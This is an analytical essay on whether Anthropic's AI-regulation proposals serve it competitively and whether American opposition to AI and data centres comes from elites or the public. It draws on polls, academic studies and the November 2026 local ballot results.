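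Amodei thus accepted liability and an agency able to stop Anthropic, as we would expect if he were sincere, and left states the power that the October draft would have taken from them. But he was writing for the public, whereas his staff had shown the draft to legislators. He also risked little by publishing the essay if he doubted that Congress would act on it, and he had reason to doubt it because President Trump had called the danger a hoax. The next bill that Anthropic circulates will be better evidence, particularly if a senator offers to remove the power to stop training and Anthropic's lobbyists defend it.

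Several parts of the plan could favour companies that are already ahead. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it little extra, while its rivals would have to catch up. Risk assessments are largely a fixed cost, which is harder for smaller companies to bear. The capability standards would favour whichever developer was best at safety, and Anthropic thinks it is. If the standards measured safety well, the rule would be working as intended, but if Anthropic's staff wrote standards that only Anthropic could easily meet, the advantage would be regulatory capture.

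The effect of the waiting period depends on which models have to wait. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another, and a two-and-a-half-month wait delays any model it covers by that long. If every powerful model has to wait, both companies are delayed equally and the leader stays four months ahead. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, only the leader is delayed and its lead shrinks to a month and a half.

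Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but noted that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. If Anthropic is the leader, it has the most to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position, but also the most to lose from one that applies to the strongest model first.

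Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, worded to cover only models that advance the frontier. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of this period "very nearly makes me speechless". It is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei proposes for the law. A sincere company could defend the difference by saying that a long wait would give rivals the lead unless a law delayed them too. An insincere company would say the same, so the 14-day wait is weak evidence of motive.

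Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which is probably more costly. In an earlier post, Parekh relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much. They may have thought the rules would help Anthropic, or that Congress would never pass them, but we can't tell which from one morning's trading.

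The other laboratories made fewer testable proposals. Altman and Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but according to Parekh they named no enforcer, waiting period or role for government. A limit without an enforcer would do little to hold back rivals, and OpenAI could choose how far to follow it. VandeHei and Allen add that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Few companies would lose money by supporting that principle.

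### Sacks calls it regulatory capture

David Sacks replied that the plan was obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as objecting that its requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He said the requirements would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses increasingly use.

Beyond the usual argument about fixed costs, a requirement to assess each model favors companies that sell a single family of models. Suppose each assessment costs $1 million. A laboratory that sells one model to millions of customers pays $1 million, but a firm that builds 200 small models for 200 clients pays $200 million. If the law covered those small models, it would destroy the second firm's business, however rich the firm was.

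But Amodei addressed his principles to frontier developers. Under the scope that Anthropic proposed in June, a firm that trains only small models would have no obligations, even if it earned more than $500 million. Unless a new bill drops those limits, the law would not cover smaller developers, and Sacks's main example fails.

His objection gains force over time. The June framework warns that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case it may make sense to define the threshold by capability. A small firm could cross such a threshold without getting any richer. The scope rules also do not mention firms that adapt someone else's large model. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. Some of them would therefore want the law to cover the same firms Sacks wants to protect. A legislator could answer him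 by exempting custom models from the bill, but those risks would then remain.

The plan also includes costs that rise with a company's size. Stopping a training run would hurt a laboratory that spends billions on training far more than it would hurt a small firm, and continued liability would expose the company with the most users to the most lawsuits. Sacks's label fits the plan's paperwork reasonably well but is a poor description of the power to stop Anthropic.

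### What researchers have found about industry influence

Kevin Wei and three colleagues tried to define capture in AI policy more carefully in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Wei has been a fellow at the RAND Corporation, which has received Open Philanthropy money for its work on AI policy. They count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. A law that helps Anthropic does not qualify if it also serves the public, and neither does a bad law that legislators wrote without industry influence.

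They listed 15 ways companies can influence policy and interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about which ones AI companies use. They also reviewed other published evidence.

| Way of influencing policy | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by steering debate towards or away from certain problems | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying legislators | 13 |
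| Influencing academic research and researchers | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers see | 9 |

The counts show how many experts thought of each method, not how well it works. None of the 17 interviewees came from the industry, and because they study AI policy in the same few institutions, they may have learned about capture from one another. Still, they described companies promoting arguments against regulation, as we would expect if companies were trying to avoid it.

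Abeba Birhane and colleagues used news coverage instead. She leads Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, whose funders include the MacArthur Foundation. The team identified 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases.

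The most common cases involved either the companies' narratives or their avoidance of existing law, for example on privacy, copyright and competition. The leading narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. If the companies had mainly been using fear to obtain strict rules, a different narrative would probably have dominated coverage of summits that governments held partly to discuss catastrophic risks. However, the method can't distinguish a company that honestly believes a rule will stifle innovation from one that is manipulating regulators, because newspapers would quote both saying the same thing, and the team counts both as capture. Journalists also choose what to report, and a company that quietly cooperates rarely makes news.

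*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the written comments that US agencies usually have to invite before they make a rule. Anyone can comment, but some scholars fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else can match. The University of Washington team gathered comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. After removing very short submissions, duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files, they had 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. They used AI models to find and sort the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand. The software missed between a tenth and a fifth of the citations in the test set.

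Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues note that this fits badly with industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy. They also conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone.

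Trade associations usually represent the same businesses, but they cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave the careful arguments to them. The team had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, and found no reliable difference. They write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but in their figures 40% of the research articles that universities cited were the universities' own, compared with 16% for businesses.

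The study covers every kind of business that comments on AI, so it cannot show how OpenAI or Anthropic behaves. It also measures what commenters cited, which may influence an official less than a phone call from a chief executive. Companies can also try to influence a rule through lobbying, hearings and the press, so the weak showing in written comments may only mean that they put their effort elsewhere.

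### How the charge of capture can serve companies

Accusing a rival of regulatory capture can be a way to influence regulation. Many voters distrust large technology companies and would normally want the government to restrain them. If an investor can persuade those voters that a safety law mainly benefits the largest companies, their distrust becomes a reason to oppose it. The investor keeps an unregulated market while appearing to defend small business.

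Wei and his colleagues questioned the sincerity of corporate accusations of capture that seemed to serve the accusers, including statements by Marc Andreessen and his firm. They also pointed out that most people in the AI debate use "capture" only in the sense that the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, in which established firms seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Researchers now also count rules that industry has made too weak. One example Wei and his colleagues give is a poor federal policy that overrides state laws. Someone who denounces Amodei's plan as capture while campaigning to override state laws without strong federal rules may therefore be asking for this second kind of capture.

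Established companies also use the argument about small firms. One of the complaints that Jack Clark of Anthropic made about the RAISE Act in 2025 was that its fines could hurt smaller companies. The bill applied only to developers that had spent heavily on training, and one of its sponsors replied that he had designed it to leave small companies out. Clark may have misread the bill, or worried about firms that would soon grow into it. Either way, he was defending small rivals against a rule that would mostly have bound his own company, whereas the theory of regulatory capture predicts that established companies will support rules that burden their smaller rivals.

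None of this shows that accusations of regulatory capture are false. In September, Amodei (2026) complained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had been accused of it for supporting regulation. A month later, the company's private draft justified a good deal of suspicion.

If the problem is fixed costs, the accusers could propose exempting firms below a specified size or having the government pay for the tests. Sacks took another position in September, saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' own responsibility (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Leaving safety to developers would spare start-ups the cost of Amodei's plan, but it would also let Anthropic and OpenAI decide when their models are safe enough to release.

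## Whether opposition to AI starts with elites or with the public

David Sacks accuses AI companies of seeking rules that favour them, but he also blames wealthy donors for the public mood. Fortune reports his claim that Open Philanthropy funded a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Amy Kremer, who chairs the conservative group Humans First, gives nearly the opposite account, in which elites want AI and ordinary people are resisting it. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), she compared the dispute over data centres to the "disconnect between the elites and the base" that produced the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement she helped to lead in 2009.

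The two accounts predict different things.

| | If elites lead | If it starts with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Who is most opposed | Rich and educated people | People of every income |
| When opposition rises | After campaigns begin | Before they begin |
| Where it is strongest | Where campaigners organise | Where people expect to bear a cost |
| What people fear | What the campaigners warn about | Things close to their own lives |

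The first row is the weakest test, because rich people can pay to persuade poorer ones. A bus driver who dislikes AI may have got that view from a video a billionaire sponsored. The rows about timing and what people fear are more informative.

"Opposition" can also mean several things in a poll. Someone may dislike AI, fear that it will wipe out humanity, or want the government to regulate it, without holding the other two views. A nurse who likes her chatbot may still want strict laws, and a translator who loathes AI may think talk of extinction is silly. Either might vote against a data centre because of the noise, regardless of their views on AI.

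### Richer Americans like AI better

In August 2026 Semafor reported on a survey of American workers that the polling company Ipsos conducted for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group that campaigns on economic inequality. Only a third of workers expected AI to improve their jobs, and those earning $100,000 or more were twice as likely to expect this as those earning under $50,000. Groundwork's Alex Jacquez called it "yet another class divide". Because Groundwork has an interest in the issue and Semafor gave no sample size, the result needs support from pollsters without that interest.

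*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted on 17–20 April, in which 43% had a favourable opinion of AI and 54% an unfavourable one. Among voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, 54% viewed it favourably. Women without a college degree were among the most negative groups, at 60% unfavourable.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted on 19–23 March. Interviewers asked how excited they were about AI and, separately, how concerned they were.

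| Answer | Lower income | Higher income | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to improve their job | 19% (under $50,000) | 40% ($100,000 or more) | Ipsos |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 29% (under $50,000) | 52% (over $200,000) | Quinnipiac |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 79% (under $50,000) | 76% (over $200,000) | Quinnipiac |

The richest households are much more excited about AI than the poorest but only slightly less concerned. They probably expect to gain more from it, through better-paid work or rising share prices, without thinking it is any safer. People with a four-year degree are both more excited than people without one (43% against 31%) and more concerned (86% against 77%).

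That last gap slightly supports the argument by Kumar and colleagues that opposing AI has become a mark of status among educated people. But 77% of people without degrees were also concerned, and a desire for status among the educated can't explain all of that concern. A national poll also includes too few novelists and academics to show what those circles think, so the argument may be right about them and still explain very little about opinion in the country as a whole.

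In Quinnipiac's poll, white-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (71% and 73%). If professional self-protection were behind the public's dislike of AI, we would expect a larger difference.

### Dislike fell while safety funding grew

Two pollsters have repeated their questions for long enough to show a trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey with Bentley University, and Quinnipiac University (2026) has published its earlier results.

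| Answer | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| The same, aged 18 to 29 (Gallup) | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs (Gallup) | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | 44% | 55% |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | – | 69% | 74% |
| Worried that AI may make my own job obsolete (Quinnipiac, workers) | 24% | 21% | 30% |

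The two questions about harm differ in their answer options as well as their subject. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose this in 2026. Quinnipiac made people pick a side or decline to answer. A campaigner can therefore truthfully say that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, citing Gallup, or that 55% do, citing Quinnipiac.

Gallup's series fits Sacks's theory badly. Dislike of AI was as common in 2023, before there were AI super PACs or paid video campaigns, as it was in 2026. It fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, even though Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its AI safety commitments from 2024 to 2025. Defenders of the theory could say that the money took time to affect opinion, and the rise in 2026 did follow the start of the large campaigns. But it also followed a year in which more people tried AI for themselves. In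 Quinnipiac's polls, the share who used it for research rose from 37% to 51%.

Young adults' views changed most. In 2023 they were less negative about AI than the average American, but by 2026 they were more negative. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reviewed earlier research from several countries and described younger and better-educated people as more optimistic about AI, so young Americans no longer fit the usual pattern. A campaign might have reached them first, because they watch a lot of online video, where both safety groups and the industry pay to promote their views. They are also looking for their first jobs, and the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. The polls can't separate these explanations, but a campaign about superintelligent AI would be an unlikely way to make people worry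 about entry-level work.

### What people worry about

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, asked Americans what effect they expect AI to have on 13 areas of life over ten years. Expectations were worst for privacy (69% expected a negative effect), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). People were hopeful only about medical research, where 57% expected a positive effect. The list did not include human extinction, so the survey doesn't measure how many people fear it, but it does show that people can find plenty to dislike about AI without being asked about catastrophe.

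Many Americans express fear of extinction from AI when a pollster asks about it. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. The poll came a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, and before the heads of the AI companies signed the extinction statement. But people can tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" without much conviction.

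Elites are more likely to have started the fear of an AI catastrophe than either of the other two attitudes. Workers can see colleagues lose jobs to software, but nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and destroy a civilisation, so most people who take that possibility seriously must have got it from an expert, a journalist or a film. The donors are partly responsible for spreading this fear, but their influence doesn't explain the rest of the public's dislike of AI well.

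### Support for regulation has a different pattern

The evidence would fit the elite theory better if opposition meant only wanting AI regulated. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was strong in all seven countries and rose with age, education and income, although richer and better-educated people are also keener on AI in the American polls.

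Their experiment tested what sort of regulation people want by having each participant choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. A proposal could aim to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, be written by governments or technology firms, and apply to one country or internationally. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either of the other features.

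Lundgren and Tallberg then compared people who combined a high income, high education and a managerial or professional job with everyone else. The elite group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation and a stronger preference for government over company control. These findings are compatible, since a bank's lawyer may want clear rules so that the bank can use AI with confidence, while a cashier wants rules that stop the bank from using it on her. The comparison was exploratory and pooled seven very different countries, so the result may not hold in the United States alone. Still, if elites were teaching the public to put safety first, we would expect them to prefer safety at least as strongly as the public does.

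Lundgren and Tallberg found that occupation made no significant difference to support for regulation, which also counts against the idea that threatened professions are the main source of that support. Left-right ideology made no significant difference either. But in Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The results probably differ because Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation in principle, while Annenberg asked people to judge a government run by a Republican president.

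### Opposition to data centres grew on its own

Annenberg's survey is especially useful because Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. Ordinary polls question new people each time, so an apparent change may come from differences between the samples. The table shows the results for all respondents in each round and the plausible range for each change, given sampling error.

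| Answer | Feb.–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
| Expects AI to have a bad effect on the US | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Wants the government to regulate AI more than it has | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |

Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while opinions of AI and of regulation hardly changed. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI did not rise either. A growing dislike of AI in general therefore did not cause the rise in opposition to data centres.

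Comparing people who use AI with those who don't supports the same conclusion. Among those who had used it often in the past month, 29% expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of those who had not used it. But the two groups opposed data centres at similar rates, 60% and 64%.

Quinnipiac found more opposition in March, with 65% against and 24% in favour, perhaps because it asked about "an AI data center" and Annenberg left out the word AI. Annenberg also let people answer "neither", as 30% did at the time. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The options didn't include a dislike of AI or of the companies behind it, so the answers show that most opponents were thinking at least partly about their bills, but not that their motives were purely local.

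### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters decided 40 of 41 local measures on data centres against the industry, though the measures varied. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell 2026) reports that some Ohio towns, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. A community in Wisconsin required voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Several votes elsewhere were advisory, so officials may ignore them. From the start of 2026 to 13 November, voters limited data centres in 46 of 47 measures, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley 2026), written for the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia.

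The near-unanimous result exaggerates how united the country is, because these towns are not a random sample of America. Many votes take place because residents collect signatures, which people seldom do where nobody objects to the project. A poll by Bowling Green State University in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, a large majority but well short of 40 out of 41.

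The locations of the votes fit the idea that people react to local harms. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, and each state already has more than 200 working data centres. But states differ in how easily residents can force a vote, so some places with as much anger may have had no ballot.

The exception was Harwood, a town of about 819 people in North Dakota. Its measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor, who opposed the measure, disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centres, as the headline implied. Passing the measure would not have affected the large data centre that the city had already approved.

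Residents who had campaigned for the measure blamed their defeat on local leaders. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the regional chamber of commerce and some residents paid for leaflets against it. One campaigner, Michael Swartz, said a rewritten summary on the ballot made the proposal sound so burdensome that he might have voted against it himself. Losing campaigners often make such claims. But if people with office and money swayed any of the 41 votes, the most likely case is Harwood, where they sided with the industry.

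Politicians and national organisations seem mostly to have followed local anger. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres for years. The large environmental groups were still scaling up their national campaigns in July 2026, when *‘A better way to be relevant’* (Colman, 2026) reported that the issue could bring them new enthusiasm and money. Jane Kleeb, who had organised landowners against an oil pipeline, told Colman it is "easier to mobilize communities to block something" than to build something. The groups had a clear interest in joining the local opposition, but it already existed.

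In Texas, Democrats made data centres a theme of their campaigns for offices from senator to agriculture commissioner. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who said that rural voters saw officials close schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". He was referring to a tax exemption that researchers expect to cost the state close to $3.3 billion, which a voter can object to without having any opinion about AI.

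### The supposed left-wing network

Supporters of Trump's AI policy instead attributed conservative opposition to left-wing organizing. In June 2026, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accused Humans First of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to set up its protests. Fox News Digital made a similar case after the group's day of protest on 18 July. Curtis (2026) repeated it on the conservative website Townhall in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* and called the group's description of itself "a lie".

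The story is partly true. Two people from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, incorporated the organisation that became Humans First in January 2026. The centre also lent it money to start. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Humans First had not repaid the loan by the summer and that Kremer would not say how large it was. Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $10.5 million by early 2024. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer has a stake in the story.

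The group launched in March as a joint project of left and right, with a progressive organiser leading one half and Kremer the other. A month later it rebranded as purely conservative, with Kremer in charge. *From effective altruists to MAGA* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes her denial that the group had taken money from Dustin Moskovitz: "I don't know who he is." That may be true and still leave an indirect link to him, through a loan from a nonprofit that his foundation had supported.

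These ties justify calling Humans First the creation of a safety group with wealthy backers, and members deserve to know it. The label "left-wing" is less accurate. Kremer helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and many of the staff and advisers she hired had worked for Trump's campaigns or promoted his cause, so they are very unlikely to be a front for Democrats. Fox also cited the fact that Green Party members had organised some of the protests. The Greens may have controlled the group, or they may simply have disliked data centres too and answered its public invitation to sign up.

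The accusers also had an interest. Curtis's article promotes the Innovation Council and reproduces its posts attacking Humans First. According to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, the council's political arm announced it would spend $100 million on Trump's AI agenda, and Sacks publicly welcomed it. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* identifies its leader as Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. This interest is a reason to check the accusers' claims, and the claims about the loan and the incorporation hold up.

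But the ties can't explain the votes. In Annenberg's first round of interviews, most of which took place before or around the launch of Humans First, more Republicans already opposed local data centres (39%) than supported them (28%). The group's June list of protest sites covered Georgia, California, Texas, Florida and Virginia, but not Ohio or Illinois, which later held 28 of the 41 votes. Harwood's campaigners organised after learning of their data centre in August 2025, months before the group existed.

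A protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, suggests that the name mattered little. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise it, was among the residents already speaking at council meetings. She told Transformer that she had learned who Kremer was only that day. The other protesters its reporter interviewed seemed to know little about the group beyond its name.

Curtis's evidence also undermines the claim that the network was "powering" a rebellion. She cites footage of sparse crowds at five of the protests as proof that people weren't interested. If they weren't, the network was too weak to have produced 40 victories in November, and it is inconsistent to call Humans First both a failure and the hidden force behind a national revolt.

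The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure* makes a related accusation about foreign money, citing an American Energy Institute report that groups opposed to data centres received more than $39 million from such donors. Like the total for Hansjörg Wyss's gifts, this figure doesn't show how much the groups spent opposing data centres. Showing that any of these groups changed a vote would require comparing towns where it was active with similar towns where it wasn't. Because 40 of the 41 results went the same way, there is very little difference for such a comparison to explain.

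### What a leader can change

Elites can change opinions. In early 2017 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal policy, such as a higher minimum wage. Those Republicans were more likely to support the policy than Republicans who were told nothing about his position. If Republicans followed Trump on data centres in the same way, his enthusiasm for building them should have won over the party.

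Republican opposition to local data centres rose from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's two rounds, although the margin of error is wider for a single party. Trump may have had more influence on how Republicans see AI itself, which 53% of them viewed favourably in the Fox poll. This would make sense if people rely on leaders for opinions about distant matters and on their own judgement about their electricity bills. Alternatively, many Republicans may not have known the president's position.

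Experiments that gave people information about AI have found modest effects on their views. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, people who read headlines about extinction rated AI as only slightly more capable of causing it, though the headlines were news items, not appeals from a politician or scientist they trusted. In the studies that Cremaschi and colleagues reviewed, support for regulation tended to rise when people learned about specific risks such as surveillance or discrimination. A campaign can therefore change people's views, particularly by increasing support for regulation. It is harder to know whether the effect lasts for months.

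### Attention after September 2026

Jacob Coxon's posts got 173 million views, which brought AI safety more attention than any campaign had bought, even if that count includes repeat views and people outside the United States. But he can't have created the dislike of AI that Quinnipiac, Fox News and Annenberg measured, because all three had finished their interviews before he resigned. At most, he gave people who already distrusted AI a reason to think about it more often.

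An issue can matter much more in an election when voters think about it more often, even if their opinions don't change. Suppose 60% of voters dislike a technology but only 5% consider it when they vote. A politician can safely ignore them, but not if the 5% becomes 50%. In November, 56% of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. The question covered both subjects, so someone angry about a water bill counted the same as someone afraid of extinction. We can't tell how much of the 56% came from Coxon, from candidates who had talked about data centres all summer, or from the data centres themselves.

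If opposition to local data centres would otherwise have stayed level, the campaigns of spring and summer 2026 added at most about 12 of the 61 points in Annenberg's figures, or a fifth of the opposition. The true share is probably smaller, since companies were also proposing new sites in those months and people could object without anyone's help. Earlier campaigns may have contributed to the 49% who were opposed at the start, but Republicans had been hearing from their own leaders that the country needed more data centres.

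Humans First seems to have reached a similar view of where the public's anger came from. A safety group worried about catastrophe had helped to create Humans First, but within months the new organisation was holding protests about data centres, because people would turn out for that issue even in the rain.
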